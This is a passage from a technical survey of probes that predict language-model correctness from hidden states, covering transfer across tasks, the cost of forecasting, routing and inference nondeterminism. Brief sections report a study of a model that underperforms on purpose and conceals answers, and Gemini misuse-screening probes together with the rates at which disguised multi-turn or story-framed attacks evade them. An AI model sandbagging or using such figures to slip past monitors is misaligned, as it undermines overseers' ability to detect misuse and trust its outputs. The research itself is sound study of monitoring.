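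| Large text embedding with logistic regression | Prompts and past results | Cities after training on trivia, six models | +0.07 to +0.22 | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Another language model, fine-tuned | That model's weights and the target's past results | MMLU, Llama 3 70B | −0.6 points of accuracy | Xiao and colleagues |
| Stated confidence | The target's replies | Trivia, six models | +0.12 to +0.30 | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
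| First-token probabilities for a one-word answer | The target's token probabilities and past results | ParaRel, Llama 3 8B | +0.20 (new subjects: −0.03) | Seo and colleagues |
| Follow-up questions, mostly after the answer | The target's replies and past results | Natural Questions, three Llama 3 models | −0.30 to −0.24 | Sam and colleagues |
| Follow-up questions, mostly after the answer | The target's replies and past results | Hate speech, three Llama 3 models | +0.12 to +0.21 | Sam and colleagues |
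| Another model's hidden states | An open model and the target's past results | Factual questions, three models | −0.012 to +0.021 | Ashuach and colleagues |
| Another model's hidden states | An open model and the target's past results | Factual questions on which models disagree | +0.015 to +0.034 | Ashuach and colleagues |
| Another model's hidden states | An open model and the target's past results | MATH problems on which models disagree | −0.011 to −0.004 | Ashuach and colleagues |

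## What a correctness probe has learned, and whether it carries over

A high AUROC doesn't show why a probe's predictions succeed. The probe's output could track how hard the question is, how confident the model is, whether the model is recalling something about the subject, or how this particular run will turn out. These are correlated on most test questions, so a probe that tracks any one of them will seem to predict correctness. The difference matters when the questions change. For example, a probe that tracks confidence will miss confident errors, which are often the ones a user most needs to catch.

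*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) gives an example in which these properties diverge. Qwen3-8B correctly solved a competition problem about complex numbers with a difficulty of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then reworded the problem in seven ways that kept its meaning, and the model solved only two of those versions.

Researchers can find out what a probe reads by testing it on cases where the candidates make different predictions:

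| What the score tracks | Cases that reveal it | Scores in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | A right and a wrong answer to the same question | The same for both |
| The model's confidence | Wrong answers the model endorses and right answers it rejects | Higher for the wrong answers |
| Recall | Wrong answers based on a real association, such as Barack Obama and Chicago | About as high as for right answers |
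| The outcome of this run | All of the above | Higher for the right answers |

### Two answers to the same question

A right and a wrong answer to the same question share that question's topic, wording and difficulty. If a probe scores the right answer higher more often than chance, it must be using something that differs between the two runs.

A pre-generation probe can't pass this test, because all answers to a question share the prompt's hidden state, so the probe gives both answers in every pair the same score. The test works only for probes that read at least part of the output.

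Kirin applied it to Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The questions were synthetic logic puzzles that give a few facts and rules, such as "If the engine starts, then it is raining", and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model answered each question four times at a temperature of 0.7.

In earlier versions of the study, the probe read the reasoning up to the line with the final answer. Kirin then found that in 56% of the answers to one set of questions, the correct conclusion appeared before that line, so the probe may have been checking answers instead of predicting them. In the version of November 2026, the probe reads at most the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin excludes runs in which an answer appears by then. The probe is linear and uses hidden states from three layers on all four loops,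 averaged over the tokens.

The first set had 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong. Kirin suspected that difficulty explained much of the result, because the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof had an AUROC of 0.686 by themselves. The second set, with 1,164 new questions, therefore had a stronger baseline with six features of the question:

| Predictor | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
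|---|---|---|
| Token confidence (probabilities of the tokens the model sampled) | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | not in the original test | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 |
| Hidden states, token confidence and question features | not in the original test | 0.734 |
| Fine-tuned language model reading the same text | 0.770 | 0.701 |

On the second set, the simple features predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states to the simple features raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the gain could be zero.

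One of the six features was the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question. Kirin included it because the hidden states contained this information. On 155 wrong answers in the first set, a probe trained to predict the model's choice picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's actual choice only 17% of the time. The model was usually right in the probe's training data, so the probe had probably learned to identify the correct option rather than predict the model's answer.

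Difficulty can't explain how well the probe separates right from wrong answers to the same question. In 73 such pairs from 43 questions in the second set, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token confidence and the question features.

Kirin's later checks suggest that the probe was detecting signs in the first 48 tokens that the model would answer quickly, which on these puzzles usually means that it will be wrong. Across all 237 pairs of one right and one wrong run, the model reached its final answer sooner in the wrong run 78% of the time. The probe ranked 76% of the pairs with a faster wrong run correctly, but only 52% of the others. This may not be true of other tasks. On GSM8K, timing barely separated right from wrong answers, and the probe ranked the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

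Much of the signal was also in the visible text. The fine-tuned language model, which read the prompt and the same 48 tokens, ranked 72% of the 73 pairs correctly, and a classifier using weighted word counts ranked 75% correctly. However, the language model's result on the first set depended heavily on how the runs were labelled. When Kirin labelled each run by its first final answer instead of its last, the language model's AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777.

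On the second set, the hidden state at the last prompt token, before generation begins, improved on the question features by only 0.026 (interval −0.010 to 0.058). A probe that forecasts correctness from that state would mostly measure how difficult these puzzles are.

To see at which loop information about an answer's quality becomes readable, Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers. Guessing would succeed 28% of the time. At layer 8, the probes' accuracy was 40% on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third.

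Kirin also tested practical uses of the signals. Accepting the 70% of answers scored highest by a probe that read up to the final-answer line gave 92.6% accuracy, compared with 88.4% when selecting by length and token confidence. But once all four answers to a question were finished, adding the 48-token probe to a baseline that included agreement among the answers gave no measurable improvement. None of seven ways of choosing a steering direction consistently made the model more accurate.

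One author did this work on one small model family, and the positive results within questions come from one logic task. On Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a closely related model, the probe ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly, with an interval from 46% to 67%.

Pre-generation probes need other ways to hold difficulty constant. One is to compare two models on questions that only one of them answers correctly. Another is to measure the probe's advantage within a group of similar questions, as Kazei did for correctness in Qwen3-1.7B. The probe beat the best text baseline by 3.0 percentage points on questions about events before the end of the model's training data, but did 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. Both margins are within the variation between data splits. Kazei suggests that the signal is weak because a model doesn't have to represent how its answer relates to the world.

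### Right answers and endorsed answers

Confidence is hard to separate from correctness because models usually endorse their right answers and reject their wrong ones. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) looked for exceptions. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each of a set of mathematics problems and questions about film actors eight times. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a question, Lu picked one of each at random and asked the model in a separate turn whether it believed the answer was correct. In one exception, a model wrongly gave 197 as the product of 14 and 14, then assigned a probability of 86% to "Yes" when asked about that answer.

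Lu kept only confident judgements, those where the probability of "Yes" was at least 70% or at most 30%. Lu took the hidden states from the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about its belief.

A simplified version of Lu's model shows what can happen to a difference-of-means probe. Suppose correctness shifts the hidden state by $+u$ for a right answer and $-u$ for a wrong one, while the model's judgement shifts it by $+v$ or $-v$. The difference between right, endorsed answers and wrong, rejected ones is then $2(u+v)$. When a probe with this direction compares a wrong answer that the model endorses with a right answer that it rejects, the average difference in score is

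$$2(u+v)\cdot\big[(-u+v)-(u-v)\big] = 4\big(\lVert v\rVert^2-\lVert u\rVert^2\big)$$

If the judgement has the larger effect on the hidden state, the probe prefers the wrong answer.

Lu fitted a difference-of-means direction in one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested it in the other subject on cases where correctness and endorsement conflicted. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction ranked wrong but endorsed answers above right but rejected ones in most pairs (57% to 87%).

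Lu then estimated separate directions for judgement and correctness. The judgement direction carried over to the other subject, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction had AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Because correctness and judgement are exact opposites in these cases, an AUROC of 0.17 for correctness is 0.83 for judgement, so even the direction meant to isolate correctness predicted the judgement.

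The hidden states may still contain information about correctness. In the simplified model, the separate correctness direction gives the wrong ranking whenever $u \cdot v$ is greater than $\lVert u\rVert^2$, which can happen if the two effects overlap. A fitted probe could correct for the overlap by subtracting the part due to judgement, but Lu tested only directions built from averages.

The conflicts are also a selected group, and Lu doesn't estimate how common they are in ordinary use. If a model judged 85% of its right answers to be correct and 85% of its wrong answers to be incorrect, a probe that detected only this judgement would have an AUROC of 0.85. Such a probe could be useful, but it would classify as correct every wrong answer that the model had judged correct.

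*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) separates what a model recognises as correct from what it outputs. The researchers fitted a direction on multiple-choice questions that models answered honestly and tested it on questions where the models concealed the answer. In one test with a model that underperformed on purpose, the direction identified the correct option 89% of the time, against a baseline of 36%. A probe that only predicted the model's output would have failed this test. The direction is therefore a poor predictor of the model's output in such cases, although it may be a good guide to which answer the model could have given.

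### Recall and truth

Some confident errors come from associations the model has learned. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly complete a sentence about where he studied, then use the same association to wrongly name Chicago as his birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares such errors with ones where the model has learned little about the subject, such as naming Portland as the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston.

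To tell them apart, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities for the next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error associated, and otherwise unassociated. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers to 12,293 prompts, along with 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The researchers then tested how well several signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers:

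| Signal in Llama 3 8B | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

For Mistral 7B, the probe on the last token had AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.92.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether it is right. This follows partly from their definitions, which count an error as associated only if the model relied on the subject at least as much as it does for a typical correct answer. Hidden states also reflect more than recall, since the probe had some success (AUROC 0.69) where the answer's probability and the subject's popularity were useless.

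A probe's overall AUROC can be high despite this weakness. Associated errors were 16% of Llama's errors, so a single probe with both AUROCs from the first row would have an overall AUROC of 0.89. Associated errors were more common for popular subjects. In the group with the most Wikipedia views, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, and the same calculation gives 0.86. A probe will therefore tend to score higher on obscure facts than on the subjects people ask about most.

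The same difference limits attempts to train models to abstain. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, and it then declined 82% of new ones. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33%.

### Moving a probe to another task

The failure of trivia-trained probes on school mathematics is part of a wider pattern. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained linear probes on each of seven datasets and tested each probe on the other six (*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, 2025). Three datasets tested mainly general factual knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), and the rest covered biology, reading comprehension and two levels of school mathematics. The probes used activations from the end of a finished answer, so the study tested checking rather than forecasting.

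Probes transferred fairly well among the three factual datasets, but most other transfers failed. *LLMs Know More than They Show* had also reported that error detectors fail to generalise across datasets. Azizian and colleagues' plot of the hidden states showed separate clusters for most tasks, and the differences between tasks were much more visible than those between right and wrong answers.

The probes' directions also differed. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, although for TriviaQA and Natural Questions it was above 0.7. Probes with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer.

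A low cosine is weak evidence that two tasks have different directions. Suppose two datasets share a true direction $d$, but each estimate contains independent noise of length $n$. The expected cosine between the estimates is then roughly

$$\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2+n^2}$$

If the noise in each probe's direction is as long as the true direction, the cosine between two probes is 0.5 even when the true direction is the same for both tasks. The fitting method also affects the cosine. Kazei measured an angle of 63 degrees, a cosine of 0.45, between a difference of means and a probe fitted to the same data and labels. The failed transfers are better evidence than the cosines, which would be more useful if compared with the cosine between probes trained on two halves of the same dataset.

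Training on a mixture of tasks helped only when the mixture included the target task. Probes trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly, and so did a more complex predictor with 16 small neural networks. A single probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as separate probes trained on each one, so someone with labelled examples of every task can use one probe for all of them.

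Cut-offs also transferred badly. Azizian and colleagues set a target of accepting at most 30% of wrong answers and tested three ways of choosing the threshold without data from the new task:

| Method | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile of tests | Right answers accepted, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
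| Conformal prediction for multiple tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard conformal prediction met the target on average but missed it badly in some tests, because questions from a new task aren't exchangeable with the calibration questions. The multi-task method kept errors low by rejecting about three quarters of the right answers.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported a similar separation between tasks in *Correctness Is a Direction*. They took the difference between the hidden state for the correct option and the mean for the wrong ones, and averaged it over 50 multiple-choice questions. They compared the directions for ARC's science questions, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between any two tasks' directions was at most 0.31, and usually below 0.17.

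Their own transfer results cast doubt on the geometric explanation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions were nearly orthogonal, yet selecting biology answers with the ARC direction was 20 percentage points more accurate than selecting them by the model's output probabilities. The biology direction brought no improvement. It came from a very small set of examples, so it was probably mostly noise. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* also reports that a single direction for the correct option carries over between multiple-choice datasets.

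Armstrong and colleagues also report that the ARC direction beat the model's output on ARC questions in all five models. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 80% with the direction and 48% with the output probabilities. But they measured the output by scoring the text of each option separately, which may greatly understate what the model can do when it sees all four options together.

The advantage also depended on the task. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a text, directions fitted to 50 examples of that task beat the output by 6.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but trailed it by 4.7 for Gemma 2 2B and 16.4 for Llama 3.2 1B.

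The evidence that a probe can beat the model's output is stronger for open questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions and measured how often a score ranked a right answer above a wrong one for the same question. A linear probe beat the best score based on the model's output by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained on about 2,000 questions of the same four types, so the result doesn't show that it would work on other types.

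Correctness probes can carry over to another model better than to another task. Kirin took probes trained on one model to rank finished answers and applied them to two sibling models, where their accuracy was within about three percentage points of that of probes trained on those models. But when Kirin used the ranking probes to predict which of the model's own sampled answers were correct, the AUROC was only 0.35 to 0.48, in a test with just 16 questions.

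### Checks before using a probe on new data

A good result on the original test set says little about a new use. Anyone considering a probe for new data should ask for the following:

- Labelled results from the new task, and a second probe trained on that task for comparison. If only the new probe works, the old one failed to transfer. If neither works, the signal may not be there. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of about ±0.07.
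- A baseline with the question's topic, length and expected difficulty, and the improvement when the hidden states are added to it. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), one task was to detect identifiers that don't exist in a database. For a Qwen model, the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, and hidden states improved the full baseline by only 0.002. On a multiple-choice task, the improvement was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama.
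- Results within groups of equally difficult questions. If the probe reads part of the output, the results should include pairs of answers to the same question, along with a check for simple differences between them, such as how soon the model answers.
- Separate figures for confident errors and for errors about well-known subjects.
- The share of wrong answers that the probe accepts on each new task at the threshold that will be used, since an average over tasks can hide a failure on one of them.
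- Test data in the format the probe will meet in use. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found that probes trained on unrealistic synthetic statements generalise poorly to text that models write themselves. Armstrong and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a direction fitted to short exam answers to choose among five free-form answers to trivia questions. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points compared with greedy decoding, although a perfect choice would have raised it by 10.7.

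## What a forecast saves compared with running the model

Anyone who can read a model's activations can usually run the model too, and running it shows the answer or refusal directly. Forecasting either one therefore makes sense only if the forecast takes much less compute than the run or comes early enough to change a decision, such as which model to use. Running the model also makes correctness easier to predict, because it gives the predictor an answer to check, but it doesn't show whether that answer is correct.

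### The cost of a forecast and of a run

A model processes the tokens of its prompt in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) estimates that parallel processing is typically 10 to 100 times more efficient than generation. A linear probe adds a few thousand multiplications, compared with billions for every token the model processes or generates.

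Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens and the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the prices of a hosting company, Fireworks AI, which charged $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written for GPT-OSS-20B. At those prices, the costs are:

| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the prompt | 200 | 0 | $0.000014 | 1 |
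| One run | 200 | 5,000 | $0.0015 | 108 |
| Five runs, reading the prompt once | 200 | 25,000 | $0.0075 | 537 |

If the model is going to run anyway, it has to read the prompt first, and the forecast is almost free.

A forecast saves little when the prompt is long and the answer short. For a 10,000-token document and a 50-token answer, processing the document costs $0.0007 and generating the answer costs $0.000015, so a forecast saves 2% of the total. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, a forecast saves nothing, because the pass that produces the hidden state also produces the answer.

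Training the probe also costs money. Generating five 5,000-token answers to each of 1,000 training questions costs $7.50. If each forecast then replaces one run, the savings cover that cost after about 5,000 questions.

The cost of a run also depends on how many requests the hardware processes at once. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, estimated that a million output tokens from Qwen3-8B on a $4-an-hour GPU cost $7.96 when the GPU handled one request at a time and $0.063 when the software kept it busy with many.

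### How well one run predicts the next

A developer who has tested a prompt may want to know whether users will get the same result. In exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would give the same output every time. But computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how rounding differences can change a language model's output. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which affects rounding. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding difference can change which one is higher, and the rest of the text then continues from a different token.

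In one test, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. The most common reply appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

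In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) measured how often the highest-scoring token changes when a request moves from a batch of one to a batch of 32. In a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, it changed at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), always where the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other. If such changes were independent, about 85% of 1,000-token answers would contain at least one. On GSM8K, 53.8% of generated answers differed between the two batch sizes. Fine-tuning to widen the gap between the top two scores reduced this to 38.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

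Reasoning models are especially sensitive to hardware and batch size because they write so much. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested greedy decoding with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On 500 MATH problems, over 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's outputs varied between combinations in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, compared with only 2.2% in a 32-bit format. In bfloat16, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point on these problems and 9.2 points on the 2024 AIME, or nearly three of its 30 problems. Its output length for a given AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

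However, a change in an answer's wording often leaves its correctness unchanged. Verma switched on and off prefix caching, which reuses earlier computations when prompts begin with the same text. In three models, this changed the wording of 34% to 47% of the answers to GSM8K problems. Based on Verma's figures, only 2% to 5% of all answers switched between right and wrong, so one graded greedy run predicted the correctness of another 95% to 98% of the time. A forecast of greedy success could be perfect in exact arithmetic, but in practice even the best one will make a few errors.

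Switching between two implementations of attention changed 39% to 55% of the texts, while repeating a run with the same implementation changed 0.86%. A developer who controls the software can therefore avoid much of the variation by keeping the same implementation.

Removing the variation entirely slows the server down. Thinking Machines' software needed 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Gond and colleagues found that one request requiring identical output could slow a whole batch of 11 from 931 tokens per second to about 415. Their alternative generates tokens at normal speed, checks them in fixed-size blocks and regenerates from the first mismatch. This suits servers where few requests need identical output, but *CoRun* (2026) found it slower than software like Thinking Machines' when all of them do. Yuan and colleagues report that using 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16 doubles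 memory use and time.

When a model's answers are sampled, repeated runs on the same question can differ. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the result of one run predicts the result of the next with an AUROC of only 0.69. The number of successes in five runs predicts it with an AUROC of 0.80, close to the highest possible AUROC of 0.81. On questions like these, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would predict the next run better than a full, graded run does, with about a hundredth of the compute.

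### Routing problems to different models

A forecast can save more when it helps to choose between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this with five settings: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning. Each setting answered by a majority vote of five samples. For a problem $x$, their router picks

$$\hat{M}(x) = \arg\max_i \big(\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda \hat{c}_i\big)$$

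where $\hat{p}_i(x)$ is the probe's estimate that setting $i$ will succeed, $\hat{c}_i$ is that setting's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to cost. Suppose a cheap setting has a 70% chance of success and a cost of 0.1, while an expensive one has a 95% chance and a cost of 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the expensive setting wins by 0.75 to 0.68. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the cheap one wins by 0.66 to 0.55.

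The paper's main result is that the router matched the strongest setting's 92% accuracy on MATH at about 70% lower cost. That figure covers only the cost of writing, although every candidate must also read each problem before the router can compare them. An appendix includes the cost of reading in the router's total:

| Test set | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | Router, with reading costs | A cheaper single setting |
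|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 problems) | 92.0% for $40.00 | 92.1% for $12.56 | GPT-OSS-20B, medium: 91.4% for $11.78 |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 93.3% for $1.74 | 93.3% for $1.13 | GPT-OSS-20B, medium: 83.3% for $0.49 |
| GSM8K (1,319 problems) | 94.4% for $2.14 | 94.5% for $0.47 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: 94.5% for $0.43 |

On MATH, the router still saved 69%, and it used the high setting for only about 1% of the problems. But using medium reasoning for every problem, without a router, would cost 71% less than high reasoning and lose only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The router solved about 35 more problems than the medium setting, for an extra $0.78. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested a simpler cascade that used Qwen2.5-Math-7B by default and switched to medium reasoning when the probe forecast that Qwen would fail. It matched the medium setting's accuracy at 17% lower cost.

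AIME 2025 has so few problems that the 95% interval for an accuracy of 93.3% runs from about 78% to 99%. The paper reports a saving of 37% excluding reading costs, but its figures of $1.15 and $1.75 give 34%. Including reading costs, the saving is 35%. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as accurate as the router and slightly cheaper.

These results come from trying many values of $\lambda$ and looking at the test scores. A user would have to choose $\lambda$ in advance and might do somewhat worse.

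Reading costs are small. With $\lambda = 1$, including them raised the router's cost on MATH from $5.34 to $5.56. With $\lambda = 0$, the reported cost fell from $28.37 to $26.18, so the two sets of figures must also differ in some other way. A user who hosts the models would also have to pay to keep three of them in memory.

A router that perfectly predicted which settings would succeed could solve 95.7% of the MATH problems for $6.44. Better probes could bring a real router closer to this result but not all the way, because each setting's success depends partly on random sampling, which probes can't predict.

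### Using one run to avoid more

After a single run, a user may want to know how often the model would repeat its answer. The usual method is to run the model several more times. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* instead trains a Behavior Forecaster to estimate that frequency from the prompt, reasoning and answer of one run. The Forecaster starts as a copy of the model, and the researchers train the whole copy along with a new output.

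For the training labels, they ran the model ten times on each prompt. If seven of the ten runs gave the same answer, each of those seven gets a label of 6/9, the share of the other runs that agreed with it. They then compared the Forecaster for OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, with two larger models that read the same text without any training on OLMo's runs. The rank correlations with the true consistency were:

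| Dataset | Behavior Forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS (factual claims) | 0.580 | 0.607 | 0.537 |
| RuleTaker (logic puzzles) | 0.627 | 0.069 | 0.245 |
| TreeCut (mathematical word problems) | 0.140 | −0.043 | 0.058 |
| All three | 0.571 | 0.308 | 0.305 |

The Forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated computation. Its advantage in prediction came mainly from the logic puzzles, and Claude did slightly better on factual claims. For a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, the Forecaster's overall correlation was 0.740, compared with 0.267 for Claude and 0.224 for GPT-5.4.

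The Forecaster needs the first run. A version given only the prompt had a correlation of 0.348, so most of the useful information was in the first run's reasoning. Training only the new output and leaving the copied model unchanged gave a correlation of 0.475. The method transferred poorly to new tasks. On a dataset left out of training, correlations were between 0.005 and 0.242, and they rose to between 0.193 and 0.539 after further training on that dataset.

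The labels required about 45,000 runs. If the Forecaster replaces nine further runs for each new prompt, it saves that many runs after about 5,000 prompts, not counting the compute used for training. The experiments compare the Forecaster with readers and simple probes, but not with a second or third run of the model, so they don't show how many reruns would predict as well as one forecast.

Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, use the first run to decide whether more are needed. Their classifier reads the hidden states from the end of an answer and scores how likely the answer is to be correct. The system keeps the answer if the score is high; otherwise it draws $n$ more answers and takes a majority vote. With $n = 10$ and low scores on 30% of questions, the system would generate an average of four answers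 per question.

### How accurate a forecast has to be

Let $r$ be the amount a forecast saves by replacing a run, $W$ the price of a wrong forecast and $a$ the forecast's accuracy. Replacing the run pays off on average if the expected loss from errors, $(1-a)W$, is less than $r$, or

$$a > 1 - \frac{r}{W}$$

At the GPT-OSS-20B prices above, the accuracy needed is:

| Price of a wrong forecast | To replace one 5,000-token run ($0.0015) | To replace five such runs ($0.0075) | To replace a million-token run ($0.30) |
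|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 85% | 25% | any |
| $0.10 | 98.5% | 92.5% | any |
| $1 | 99.85% | 99.25% | 70% |
| $10 | 99.985% | 99.925% | 97% |

"Any" means that running the model is a greater loss than a wrong forecast. For short runs, a forecast has to be extremely accurate unless errors do very little harm, as in Ashok and May's early exit.

A predictor that can defer needs this accuracy only on the questions where it commits to a forecast. Suppose an error costs $0.10, each forecast replaces five runs, and the predictor commits on 40% of questions with 97% accuracy. Each forecast then saves $0.0075 in runs and loses an average of $0.003 through errors. This reduces the cost over all questions by 24%, even if the predictor would be far less accurate on the other 60%.

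The formula holds only if a test run always predicts later behaviour correctly. If the run predicts it with accuracy $b$, the forecast's accuracy $a$ need only exceed $b - r/W$. Variation in the server's batches might reduce $b$ to 0.97, for example. For a one-dollar error and a single 5,000-token run, that would lower the required forecast accuracy from 99.85% to 96.85%.

Routing an easy problem to an expensive model wastes a little money, while routing a hard one to a weak model may lose a correct answer. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two errors. If a correct answer is worth $V$ and the most expensive setting costs $C$ per problem, the best choice is roughly $\lambda = C/V$. The high-reasoning setting cost $0.008 per MATH problem, so the router that saved 69%, with $\lambda = 0.10$, suits someone who values a correct answer at about eight cents.

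Someone who values each correct answer at a dollar should set $\lambda$ close to zero. With $\lambda = 0$, the router got 93.1% of the MATH problems right for $26.18, while high reasoning alone got 92.0% right for $40.00. The 55 additional correct answers would be worth $55, about four times the $14 saved on computation.

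## Who can read a model's activations in practice

To read a model's activations, someone has to run its weights on the prompt or have access to a computer that does. Developers can do this with all of their own models, but most other people can do it only with open-weight ones. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) places grey-box access between black-box and full white-box access. It gives users some internal information, such as token probabilities or activations. A probe only has to read activations, so grey-box access can be enough.

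### Developers

A developer can read activations both in tests before release and while the model is answering users. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind now runs in public versions of its Gemini models. The probes read the hidden states of a middle layer as Gemini processes the prompt. If a probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene instead of letting Gemini continue.

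These probes are trained on labels that describe the request, so they classify prompts and don't predict Gemini's answers. But a probe trained on Gemini's own refusals could run at the same point.

The main difficulty was long prompts. The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens. Suppose a 100-token request for malware is hidden in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, and each token of the request scores 10 while all others score 0. The average is then only about 0.001. In tests, this kind of probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. In simplified form, its score is

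$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

where $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is a weight that the probe learns to compute from the token's hidden state. It missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts, although its training data contained only short ones.

The selected probe did worse when attackers disguised their requests. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same prompts as text, missed 14% and 21%. Flash also had a slightly lower overall error, 2.0% against 2.6%, on a weighted measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. But the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the probe for most prompts and passing the uncertain 8% to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the margins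 of uncertainty were wide.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) similarly estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, both companies arrived at designs in which probes screen all traffic and a larger model examines only the cases they flag.

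Anthropic used a different method in its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, *System Card*, February 2026). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains two copies of a model together. The first turns a hidden state $h$ into a short text, and the second turns that text back into an estimate $\hat{h}$. Training reduces the average of $\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2$, so the text has to carry information about $h$. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the hidden states.

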